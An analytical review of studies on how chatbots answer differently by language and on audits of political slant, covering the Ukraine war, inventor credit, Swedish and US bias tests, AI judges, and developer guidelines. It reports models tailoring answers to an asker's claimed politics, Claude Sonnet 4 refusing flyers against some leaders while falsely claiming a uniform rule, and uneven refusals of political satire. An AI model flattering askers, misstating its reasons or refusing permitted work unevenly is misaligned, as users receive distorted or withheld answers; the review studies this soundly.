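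This measure is harsher than it looks, because a response that gives the Indonesian emergency number and then adds the American one counts in full towards the first term. Responses of that kind were the largest group, at 17.5% of the total. They waste the reader's time but don't mislead anyone. In another 6.5% of responses, the American answer replaced the local one. These are errors by anyone's standard, including an American's, since a user in Jakarta who trusted such an answer could dial the wrong number.

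The researchers also compared models before and after post-training and found more US bias afterward. The mix of languages in the pretraining text can't explain that difference.

### Inventors

Credit for inventions is less clear-cut. Russians celebrate Alexander Popov as the inventor of radio, while Italians celebrate Guglielmo Marconi. Popov's 1895 demonstration and Marconi's 1896 patent are both documented, but whether either counts as inventing radio depends on what "inventing" means.

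In *Same question, different history*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models about 21 disputes over credit in 12 languages and analysed 75,896 responses. Only 4.6% credited one person without mentioning a rival or a dispute. But which people the models named depended on the language of the question.

| Claimant | Associated language | Named in that language | Named in other languages |
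|---|---|---|---|
| Popov (radio) | Russian | 85% | 48% |
| Bi Sheng (printing) | Chinese | 98% | 79% |
| Santos-Dumont (aeroplane) | Portuguese | 81% | 66% |
| Meucci (telephone) | Italian | 89% | 83% |
| Wright brothers (aeroplane) | English | 99% | 98% |

Across all 49 claimants, asking in a claimant's associated language raised the odds of naming that person by about 80%, which would turn a 50% chance into 64%. Answers in the associated language were slightly shorter, so length doesn't explain the increase. The invention of MRI scanning served as a control because its main claimants all share English as their associated language, and the researchers found little or no effect of language there.

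As the researchers expected, the effect was stronger for people commemorated with more national statues, stamps and holidays. But Choe Yun-ui, a Korean printer for whom they found no such honours, still gained 11 points in Korean. The length of a claimant's Wikipedia article in each language explained very little of the effect. The most likely cause is the wider body of text in each language, which nobody outside the companies can measure directly. The researchers also couldn't separate the effect of the question's language from that of the answer's language, because the models almost always replied in the language of the question.

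A model that names Popov when asked in Russian but leaves him out when asked in Danish may say nothing false in either answer, but the omissions still run in a consistent direction. Nearly every answer about the aeroplane names the Wright brothers, whatever the language, but Santos-Dumont is missing from about a fifth of the answers in Portuguese and about a third of those in other languages. Someone can object to this without deciding who built the first aeroplane, because the objection is only that the model had the information and disclosed it unevenly. The remedy may be simple, since the share of answers that left out every rival fell from 11.2% to 3.1% when the question itself named two claimants.

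### Borders and wars

Disputes over territory involve higher stakes and fewer agreed facts. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, then translates the answers into English for a language model to classify. An error in either translation could look like a political difference. *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) tries to separate the effect of a model's training text from the effect of the language of the question. It questions four models, trained mainly on Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English text respectively, in all four languages, so that answers can be compared both between models and between languages.

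The articles a chatbot retrieves can widen the differences between its answers in different languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gave a model articles from a collection of 118 million state-media items, then asked it about disputed territories. The answers diverged most across languages when the model received only foreign-language coverage from the state associated with the question's language, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian. Earlier research using Wikipedia found that answers agreed most when the model could draw on articles in many languages.

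The broadest recent test concerns the war in Ukraine. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash twenty statements in 112 languages, ten times each. Ten statements favoured Russia, for example that NATO's expansion bears substantial responsibility for the war, and ten favoured Ukraine. The balance is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a negative figure means the answers lean towards Ukraine.

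The balance was negative in every language. It was −70.5 in Ukrainian, −53.9 in Swedish, −45.0 in Russian, −42.7 in Mandarin and −27.3 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. When Chupilkin assigned languages to countries, the results resembled real political divisions. Among 41 donor countries, those whose languages produced more pro-Ukrainian answers tended to have given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38.

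Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda may have entered the training text, but doesn't trace any of it there. Ordinary journalism could produce the same pattern, because newspapers in Poland and Algeria cover the war differently without anyone planting stories. Poor comprehension could explain the Sango result, since a model that only half understands a statement will tend to give it a middling score whichever side the statement favours, which pulls the balance towards zero. This explanation fits Russian and Mandarin poorly, because leading models handle both languages well.

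### Values

The same models may also express different values in different languages. Anthropic studied this across the 20 languages people use most with Claude. According to The Decoder, the study used 309,815 anonymised conversations from two weeks in May 2026. *One Model, Many Personalities*, by hilaryan, reports that Claude was most deferential and brief in Arabic, most cautious in English and most candid about its own limitations in Dutch. Anthropic said it wasn't yet sure how much of this variation was desirable. The differences may also be modest, because the study's four dimensions captured only about 15% of the variation that remained after Anthropic accounted for the task, the topic and the user's own values. A Claude model assigned the labels, so it could have labelled politeness differently in different languages.

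The Argument came to a more reassuring conclusion. Its writer paid people to translate a set of questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, then asked three chatbots each question three times per language. Liberal values were "remarkably consistent across chatbots". Three repetitions could easily miss small differences, but the result fits Chupilkin's. In both experiments the answers leaned the same way in every language, though in Chupilkin's, which was larger, the strength of the leaning varied by language.

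### Errors and real disagreements

*Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) classifies such differences. It has a model answer the same question separately from documents in two languages, then labels the two answers compatible, contradictory or different for cultural reasons. The question is always in the same language, so a difference must come from the documents and not from a clumsy translation of the question.

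Steinert and Kazenwadel asked an old version of ChatGPT how many people had died in particular air strikes. Its estimates were about a third lower in the attacker's language than in the language of the people attacked. These answers contradict each other, because the number of dead doesn't depend on the language of the question. If historians can't establish the number, the honest answer is the same wide range in both languages.

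Whether Russia was justified in going to war is a different kind of question, and a model whose answers reflect what speakers of each language tend to think is arguably representing a real disagreement. But a user's language is a bad guide to their opinions. Millions of people in Ukraine, Latvia and Kazakhstan speak Russian, and a model that gives them answers more favourable to Moscow is in effect using their language to predict their politics. Many disputes also combine the two kinds of question. Which army controls a town is a matter of fact, so a chatbot should report it identically in every language, whatever it says about who has a right to the town.

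### Concepts that a system can't represent

Some critics think that adding text will never be enough. In 2024 Paula Helm and colleagues described what they call language modelling bias, in which a system's design makes it represent some languages less accurately than others, so speakers of those languages have to simplify what they say. They treat the shortage of data as a separate problem.

Language tools built around English can lose distinctions that other languages make. One such tool is a kind of dictionary that links words in hundreds of languages through a shared list of about 100,000 meanings, which its builders took from an English database. Swahili and Japanese both have separate words for raw and cooked rice, but English has one, so the dictionary links all of these words to a single meaning. Adding more Swahili words won't help, because the list has no separate meanings for raw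 and cooked rice. Programs that translate through English can lose distinctions in the same way. French and Italian both distinguish a female cousin from a male one, but English doesn't, so the French word for a female cousin can be translated as the Italian word for a male one.

The argument is weaker for chatbots. Helm and colleagues report that a leading translation program turned "my brother is three years younger than me" into a Hungarian sentence that means "my elder brother is three years younger than me". Hungarian normally uses different words for elder and younger brothers, and the program chose the more frequent one. But the English sentence makes clear that the brother is younger, so a system that takes the whole sentence into account has enough information to choose correctly. A language model has no fixed list of meanings, and more or better Hungarian text could teach it the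 distinction. Helm and colleagues also cite some evidence that language models have a built-in handicap, because the usual way of splitting words makes them learn more slowly from languages with complicated word forms. More text can make up for slow learning, but only in languages where enough text exists.

Any Hungarian speaker can point out that the translated sentence contradicts itself, so measuring this fault doesn't require a standard that is neutral between English and Hungarian, whichever systems have it.

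### The charge of epistemic injustice

Helm and colleagues consider such failures unjust as well as inaccurate. They draw on the philosopher Miranda Fricker's 2007 account of epistemic injustice, a wrong done to somebody as a knower. In testimonial injustice, people believe a speaker less because of prejudice, as when a jury discounts a black witness's testimony. In hermeneutical injustice, a person can't make sense of an experience or explain it to others because society lacks the concept. Fricker's best-known example is a woman who suffered sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

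Khanna and Li find two kinds of epistemic injustice in language models. They argue that a model that processes Swahili badly in effect treats a Swahili speaker's testimony as less reliable, and that one trained on isiZulu text without words for dinosaurs or evolution can't support scientific discussion in isiZulu. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) adds an injustice of access, in which speakers of neglected languages receive different information because developers gave those languages low priority. Mollema's *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that models help to gradually erase non-Western ways of understanding the world.

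Not all of these results fit Fricker's categories well. Testimonial injustice requires the hearer to be prejudiced, and a model that garbles a Swahili sentence is more like a bad telephone line than a prejudiced listener. Other philosophers, including David Coady, also count the unfair distribution of knowledge and education as an epistemic injustice, and Mollema notes that Fricker later recognised this kind. It fits better here because Yoruba speakers can complain without proving that anybody is prejudiced if a company charges them the same price as other users for a model that does 13% worse in their language.

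Another criticism is that marginalised people often have good concepts that others don't use. Hungarian speakers, for example, have a word for a younger brother. Mollema borrows the term "contributory injustice" from Gaile Pohlhaus for cases where others wilfully neglect such concepts. Whether a developer's neglect is wilful would depend on what it knew and what a repair would have cost. The erasure Mollema describes is harder to establish, because it is a prediction about how people will think after years of using these systems. Comparing a model's answers in different languages can't test that prediction.

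### How much weight each language should get

Combining results from every language into one overall figure or one answer requires deciding how much each language counts. Weighting languages by number of speakers treats people equally, while weighting them by available text follows the written record. Giving every language the same weight treats language communities equally, as the United Nations General Assembly does with states. All three methods are defensible, and none was devised to favour anyone in a particular dispute.

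Different ways of weighting languages give very different results. Swahili has about 80 million speakers and Breton about 200,000, so weighting by speakers gives Swahili 400 times as much influence. In 2023 the two had about the same number of Wikipedia articles, so weighting by article count gives them about the same influence. Giving each language an equal share would make their influence the same regardless of how many articles they had.

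Chupilkin's figures show how the choice of weights can affect a country's score. He weights each country's official languages equally, which makes the Central African Republic the most Russia-leaning country of all, with a balance of −38.3. Its official languages are Sango, at −27.3, and French, which must therefore be at about −49. Nearly everyone there speaks Sango and perhaps a third speak French, so Sango would get about three-quarters of the weight if the languages were weighted by number of speakers, but almost none if they were weighted by amount of text.

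| Weighting | Sango | French | Balance for the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| By speakers | 75% | 25% | −32.8 |
| Equal shares | 50% | 50% | −38.3 |
| By available text | about 0% | about 100% | −49.2 |

The average country in Chupilkin's data has a balance of −47.9. Weighting by text would therefore move the Central African Republic from the Russia-leaning extreme to slightly more pro-Ukrainian than average, even though the models' answers would be the same.

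Researchers sometimes build one of these weightings into a measure of bias. Khanna and Li subtract a language's offline strength, which includes its number of speakers, from its online presence, and call the result over- or under-representation. For countries that share a language, Mor-Lan and colleagues instead compare models with a standard that gives each country roughly equal weight. They conclude that answers in Spanish over-represent Mexico and under-represent Honduras. But Mexico has more than ten times as many people as Honduras, so assuming that a Spanish speaker is Mexican will be right far more often than assuming they are Honduran. If the standard weighted countries by their number of speakers, some of the measured bias would count as accuracy.

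No weighting of the languages is neutral between these standards, but many findings hold under any weighting. The American emergency number is wrong in Jakarta regardless of how much weight Indonesian gets. The balance on Ukraine was negative in all 112 languages, so any weighted average of them falls on Ukraine's side, between −27.3 and −70.5.

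## Audits and surveys of political slant

According to Vivek in Digital Trends, Google says it built Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, and OpenAI says ChatGPT is objective by default. To check a chatbot for slant, a lean towards one political side, researchers have to decide what a chatbot without a slant would do, and they have decided this in many different ways. The missing-standard claim would look strong if their verdicts always depended on that decision, and weaker if very different standards kept producing the same verdict.

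### Comparisons with voters and parties

The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) summarises several such audits. In 2024 David Rozado gave 24 models eleven political orientation tests, and most of the models scored left of centre. Yang and colleagues questioned 43 models about that year's US presidential race and found that 76% leaned towards the Democrats.

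A test's author chooses where its "centre" lies, so other researchers compare models with real voters. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 1,540 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and compared each model's answers with those of Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning respondents. A model midway between the parties would be closer to the Democrats on about half of the questions. The six models were closer to the Democrats on 57% to 63% of them, and on 75% to 82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most.

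People rarely ask chatbots to fill in questionnaires. *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* criticised an early study for giving the model little room to decline and for putting dozens of questions into one request. *IssueBench* (2025) instead gives models writing tasks taken from real users' requests and measures how often the text they write supports a policy. On 20 American issues, all the models it tested leaned towards the Democrats' position.

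Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, adapted this method for Sweden's election of September 13, 2026. They took 97 policy proposals from websites that match Swedish voters with parties, added ten of their own, and combined each with 77 writing tasks in three wordings. Six models produced just over 148,000 texts. A seventh, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text by how far it supported the proposal. For the texts written in response to the neutral wording, the researchers calculated

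distance from a party = average of |model's score − party's position|,

where both figures run from −2 (complete disagreement) to 2 (complete agreement). The Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc, were closest to all six models. But after the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons they had made, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), a press release about the study, says that the models usually ended up in the middle of Swedish politics.

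That conclusion is stronger than the results support. No party's position can be 0, so a model that wrote a balanced text on every issue would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to the party with the mildest opinions. The distances in the study run from 1.45 to 1.92. OpenAI's model mostly wrote balanced texts on 77 of the 107 issues, so its distances probably depend more on how firmly each party holds its views than on the model's politics. The statistical test could also miss a real lean. Grok was 1.49 points from the Moderates, who lead the right bloc, and 1.92 from the Left Party, but even that gap wasn't statistically significant.

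The neutral wording is another problem. The paper's example asks for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro, which most people would read as a request to argue in favour. With this wording, no model mostly opposed any of the 107 proposals, even though the proposals included both lower taxes and a new wealth tax.

Comparisons between models are safer, because all six received the same prompts. Grok's texts on balance opposed a third legal gender (−0.46), while the other models' texts supported it (0.83 on average). Grok's texts also supported repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act much more strongly than the others did (1.92 versus 0.79). The conservative position is to oppose a third legal gender and support the repeal, so a tendency to agree with whatever the prompt proposes can't explain both results.

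### Readers' perceptions

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a survey by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans whether the answers were slanted. On 18 of the questions, respondents thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw a slant in those of seven.

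The agreement between the parties is the most important result. If people measured slant only from their own position, Democrats should have found a moderately left-wing answer neutral. In a later round, which *AI's Political Architecture* (Hall) dates to late summer 2025, Republicans again saw more left-wing slant than Democrats did, but Democrats still saw it in three of the five major models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the answers they found unslanted as better than slanted ones.

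Readers can also explain a complaint in terms that don't depend on their party. An answer from one of Alibaba's models contained an argument for abolishing the death penalty, with no mention of victims' families or the possibility of deterrence. A reader who opposes the death penalty can see that both are missing. But readers may not notice when an answer leaves out a fact they have never heard of, and they may mistake an unwelcome fact for slant.

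### Equal help for opposing requests

Another approach compares how a chatbot treats each political side. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policies paired with a request to argue for the Republicans'. A Claude model scored each pair on whether the two answers were equally helpful. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.

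| Model | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without any, so small differences in score may have nothing to do with the models themselves. *Anthropic Publishes Election Safeguard Benchmarks Ahead of US Midterms* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% in April 2026. With scores this close to the maximum, the test is no longer of much use for determining which leading model is more even-handed.

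A paired test covers only requests that have a natural opposite. It would miss a chatbot that argued both sides well when asked to but leaned left when answering open questions. It also weights all topics equally, so an obscure dispute counts as much as abortion.

OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025 instead used a rubric listing five behaviours that count as biased: presenting political opinions as the chatbot's own, covering one side more fully, escalating the user's political language, dismissing the user's view, and refusing to engage without good reason. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 showed less bias than any earlier OpenAI model. Evaluators can use a rubric to find fault with a single answer, which they can't do with a paired test. But this rubric combines faults that have a political direction with faults that don't, so a chatbot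 that gave its own opinion on everything would score badly even if it sided with each party half the time.

A Spanish audit applied a simpler rule, that a chatbot shouldn't recommend a party. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that researchers asked six assistants 61 questions in four languages, such as which party handles immigration best. The assistants recommended a party outright in 10.2% of their answers. Grok did so in 40.6% of its answers and ChatGPT in 14.3%, down from more than 43% in January.

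The Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations and the conservative People's Party 15.7%. Whether the Socialists' share is too high depends on whether parties should get equal shares or shares that match their votes, a question that matters only if chatbots should recommend parties at all.

### Criticism of governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tests whether AI models treat governments equally. In March 2026 the Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of the places (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States) have no such laws or rarely enforce them. The models refused 34% of the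 requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones.

The averages conceal large differences between models. GPT-5.2 refused at almost the same rate for both groups (24% and 23%), while Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% of requests about restrictive places and 16% of the others. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's president included the claim that the same rule applied to political figures in every country, which was false because the model wrote the flyers against Trump.

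The refusals themselves are harder to judge. The prompt said a protest was taking place in the country concerned, and handing out such a flyer is more dangerous in Bangkok than in London, so the two requests are not entirely alike. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls the pattern censorship, but the Board says it can't tell whether companies intended it.

When the Board asked for opinions, the models were more likely to say that a user should support a permissive government than a restrictive one, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government. Of the 232 answers that advised against protesting in restrictive places, 57% included reasoning that mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive places. The models thus favoured democracies by one measure and authoritarian governments by two others,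 and concern for users' safety may explain part of the difference.

### Answers that depend on who asks

A model may also answer an auditor differently from a user. After finding that the six models they tested leaned towards the Democrats, Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most divisive survey questions, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share of questions on which the models were closer to the Democrats fell from 70–77% to 14–43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%.

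Törnberg and Schimmel suggest that the models assume by default that an unidentified asker is on the left. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time if the asker gave no identity, and 87% of the time if the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat. Most of the models guessed that the unidentified asker was a researcher or pollster.

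This explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. A model's account of what an asker wants is weak evidence of how it reached its answer. Telling the models that the asker was a university researcher changed very little, which could mean that they had already assumed this or, more simply, that whether the asker is a researcher doesn't affect their answers. Even if this explanation is right, people who don't mention their politics will still get the left-leaning answers.

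Most users don't say which party they support, but a chatbot may infer it from earlier conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has presented such personalisation as a solution. According to Jewish World Review, Altman said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default version as neutral as possible, but that "neutral" means different things to different people.

Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy tested how personalisation affects ChatGPT's answers to political questions in the last days before the 2026 midterm elections. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) presents preliminary results from 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account received the same questions four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, one from Anthropic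 and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to 3 (favours the Republicans) without being told whether memory was on.

Turning on memory shifted answers slightly towards the user's own party, by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. Only two of 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright. The judges found no substantial differences in tone or sources, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise.

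These effects are much smaller than the ones Törnberg and Schimmel found, probably because a remembered conversation is a weaker hint than a declaration of party loyalty. Averaging can also hide them. If Democrats' answers move a tenth of a point left and Republicans' move a tenth of a point right, an auditor who averages over equal numbers of each will find no change. The Princeton researchers avoided this by comparing answers within each user's account, without having to decide what a neutral answer would be.

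### AI judges as measuring instruments

Language models marked the answers in most of these audits, because paying people to read 148,000 texts would be too expensive. But a model used as a judge may share the slant it is supposed to measure. A left-leaning judge, for example, might rate left-leaning answers as neutral. Hall compares companies that use their own models as judges to students who grade their own exams.

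Anthropic checked its results by having other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Chance could produce much of this agreement. The six models' scores average about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Models that learned from much of the same text may also agree because they make the same mistakes.

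The graders also applied different criteria. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one of them said only that the issue was complex and people had different views. Claude marked such pairs as failures because one side's request hadn't been fulfilled. The two graders differed most on Llama 4, the lowest-scoring model.

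An AI judge can also err in the opposite direction from the one critics expect. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. An auditor using such a judge could report a left-wing slant in neutral answers and overlook a right-wing slant in others.

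Deciding whether a model has refused a request is easier than rating the slant of a text. The Oversight Board's automated classifiers agreed with human reviewers about refusals 97% of the time on a sample of 390 answers. Hall reports that models' ratings of slant often differ from those of American readers, although this doesn't show which ratings are wrong. Bruinsma and colleagues have prepared a sample of 540 of the Swedish texts for two people to check, but the check isn't finished.

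Some study designs cancel out a judge's constant errors. If both Princeton judges rated every answer half a point too Republican, the difference between answers with and without memory would stay the same. A judge that detected slant in only one direction would be a bigger problem, because it would detect the shift in Democrats' answers but miss the shift in Republicans'.

### Where the verdicts agree and where they flip

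| Standard | Result | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| American voters' survey answers (Törnberg and Schimmel) | All six models are closer to Democrats | The result reverses when the asker claims to be a conservative |
| Swedish parties' positions (Bruinsma and colleagues) | No significant lean towards any party; Grok is more conservative on several issues | Balanced texts are about equally far from every party |
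| Readers' perceptions (Harrison) | Most models seem left-leaning, even to Democrats | Readers may take an unwelcome fact for slant |
| Equal help for opposing requests (Anthropic) | Four of six models score at least 94% | The test misses a lean in answers to open questions |
| A list of biased behaviours (Axios on OpenAI) | GPT-5 is less biased than earlier models | The company wrote the list and its own model did the marking |
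| The same user's answers without memory (Center for Information Technology Policy) | Memory moves answers slightly towards the user's party | The comparison doesn't show whether ChatGPT leans overall |
| No recommendation of a party (Catalan News) | About one answer in ten breaks the rule | An answer can steer a voter without naming a party |
| Equal willingness to criticise governments (Oversight Board) | Models refuse more often when the government is restrictive | Criticism is more dangerous in some countries |

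The results agree most on the default answers that models give to American political questions. Most models lean left on questionnaires and in writing tasks, give survey answers close to those of Democrats, and strike readers of both parties as left-leaning in their ordinary answers. These methods have different weaknesses, so neither a badly designed questionnaire nor readers' prejudices could explain all of the results.

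A defender of the missing-standard claim can correctly reply that all four methods use the middle of American politics as their zero point, and that nothing makes this point neutral. The Swedish results illustrate this. Bruinsma and colleagues suggest that models can lean towards the Democrats in the United States without leaning towards any Swedish party because Swedish politics is further left than American politics. But both results can be true, just as a town can be north of Rome and south of Oslo. People can accept that a model is left of the American public whether or not they agree with the public's views, and a company's promise not to favour either side would give them a reason to object to that lean.

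A model can look the most biased on one test and the least biased on another. In Anthropic's paired test, Llama 4 Maverick was by far the least even-handed of six models. But it was the closest to the centre, at −0.42, on the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire that Törnberg and Schimmel scored from −2 (left) to 2 (right). Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness but between −1.10 and −1.18 on the questionnaire. The two tests measure different things. A model can argue equally well for either side and still favour one side in its own answers, so a company that cites only one of the tests is leaving out something its users might care about.

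Findings about Grok vary even more. American readers in 2025 rated it the most left-wing of the major models, but it scored as highly even-handed in Anthropic's test. In the Swedish study it was the most conservative on migration, crime and gender, and in Spain it recommended the Socialists and the People's Party about equally often. Some of the variation must come from changes to Grok, since the studies used different versions over more than a year. Kulp (2025) reports in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses* that the traits chatbots associated with American candidates also shifted over time. A disagreement between two audits therefore supports the claim that no neutral standard exists only if they tested the same version of a model under the same conditions.

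### Factual questions that divide the parties

The standards conflict most sharply when the parties disagree about a fact. In the United States, Republicans are more likely than Democrats to doubt that human activity is the main cause of recent warming. A chatbot that says human activity is the main cause will sound like a Democrat, while one midway between the parties would have to express more doubt than climate scientists think the evidence supports.

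Suppose an auditor chooses ten factual claims on which two parties disagree, and the evidence supports the left-wing party on seven of them. A chatbot that answers all ten correctly will side with the left seven times, so an auditor who expects an even split will report a left-wing slant. The chatbot could produce an even split only by getting at least two answers wrong. If the auditor had instead chosen ten claims on which the evidence supports the right-wing party seven times, the same chatbot would appear to lean right.

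Vocabulary can have the same effect. A report from the Manhattan Institute compares AI systems' language with that of Republican and Democratic members of Congress. Republicans often call the American tax on inherited wealth the "death tax", while Democrats usually use its legal name, the "estate tax". By this comparison, a model that uses the legal name will sound slightly more Democratic.

Paired tests have a milder version of the problem. Anthropic's test checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. If one request is to argue that vaccines cause autism and the other is to argue that they don't, the chatbot can meet that standard only by exaggerating the evidence for the first claim or holding back evidence for the second. Anthropic also wants Claude to be factually accurate, so it has to leave such pairs out of the test or accept a lower score on them.

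Accuracy isn't automatically a neutral standard in practice, because someone has to decide which answers are correct. In 2024 Suyash Fulay and colleagues trained models to score truthful statements higher than false ones, and found that the models also tended to score left-leaning statements higher. People will disagree about whether the truth leans left or the collections of "true" statements do, and the experiment doesn't settle the question. A party that distrusts the experts who decided which answers are correct has little reason to accept an audit based on their judgments.

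Auditors can avoid part of this conflict by counting errors instead of agreements. They could test a chatbot on 100 factual claims that are awkward for the left and 100 that are awkward for the right. If it gets 12 of the first group wrong and 4 of the second, its errors favour the left three times as often as the right. A chatbot that got everything right would show no slant, whichever side the facts supported more often. If the groups were different sizes, the auditors could compare error rates.

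This works best when both parties accept the source of the answers, as they usually do for the text of a bill, a senator's recorded votes or the names on a ballot. Chatbots still get such facts wrong. The Princeton researchers cite a *Washington Post* test from October 2026 in which chatbots writing voter guides sometimes invented electoral races or misidentified candidates.

An even split is easier to defend when a question is about values, but chatbots can also apply it where it isn't justified. In February 2024 someone asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's internet jokes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it answered that this was up to each person to decide. Hall argues that a model should lay out the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values and state the conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

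## The standards that developers and governments have written down

Some AI companies have put rules much like Hall's into the documents that guide their models, and governments have started writing their own. These documents are the best evidence of the epistemic baseline their writers want a model to have, especially where they specify which sources and experts count, whose agreement settles a question, and what to do when authorities conflict. They don't reliably show how a model behaves, because training can fail and a company may not publish every instruction.

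### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. In the first version, from May 2024, OpenAI wanted models to inform people without trying to change their minds. In one example, a user rejected a correction and insisted that the Earth is flat. OpenAI preferred a reply saying that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs, and classed a reply that repeated the scientific evidence as a violation.

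By February 2025 OpenAI had a new rule, "Assume an objective point of view". On a disputed question, a model should describe the significant views, particularly those that reliable sources support, and give each one attention according to how much support and evidence it has. It should also point out when a view conflicts with the evidence or with a consensus. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* presented the new version as embracing intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. OpenAI treated a few moral questions as settled, so the model was to say plainly that slavery is wrong, though it was to take no side on abortion.

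OpenAI didn't list the reliable sources or specify whose support counts. Suppose 60% of a country's public believes that a pesticide causes cancer, but only 10% of toxicologists do. An answer based on public opinion would give most of its space to that claim, while one based on specialist opinion would mention it briefly. The reference to evidence is a reason to follow the toxicologists here, but there is no similar reason to choose one group on abortion, where "support" could mean support among the user's compatriots, moral philosophers or everyone alive.

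On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness as the foundation, and people's instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what they value. Objectivity isn't one of the five, so an argument for it presumably has to start from honesty or human agency. OpenAI also dropped much of its detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but it leaves critics with fewer written rules to quote and test a model against, and they can only infer a model's judgment from its answers.

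### Claude's constitution

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serve people on both sides of political divides. By default, Claude should keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself, use neutral terms, and be able to argue for a position in words that position's supporters would accept. This reticence mainly covers questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, such as the ethics of abortion. The constitution rules out "false balance", and where the evidence is clear, as it is about the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it.

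Anthropic also wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence and sound reasoning, even when that puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies. This keeps Claude from repeating an agency's mistake out of deference, but Claude has to recognise the mistake using judgment that comes from training Anthropic designed. Somebody who thinks a chatbot should always defer to the public health authorities could reasonably reject this rule. At least as written, then, the rule is the kind of contestable view about whom to believe that the strong embedding claim describes.

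Anthropic's guidance on even-handedness, published with its paired test in November 2025, also includes the aim that nobody should be able to tell from Claude's answers whether it is conservative or liberal. That makes sense for abortion but is harder to achieve on the causes of global warming, where an accurate answer sounds like a Democrat's. The ban on false balance suggests that Anthropic would put accuracy first.

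### Grok, Grokipedia and Wikipedia

Elon Musk's company xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In the prompts, xAI told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July 2025 xAI added instructions to look for sources representing all parties to a controversy and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased.

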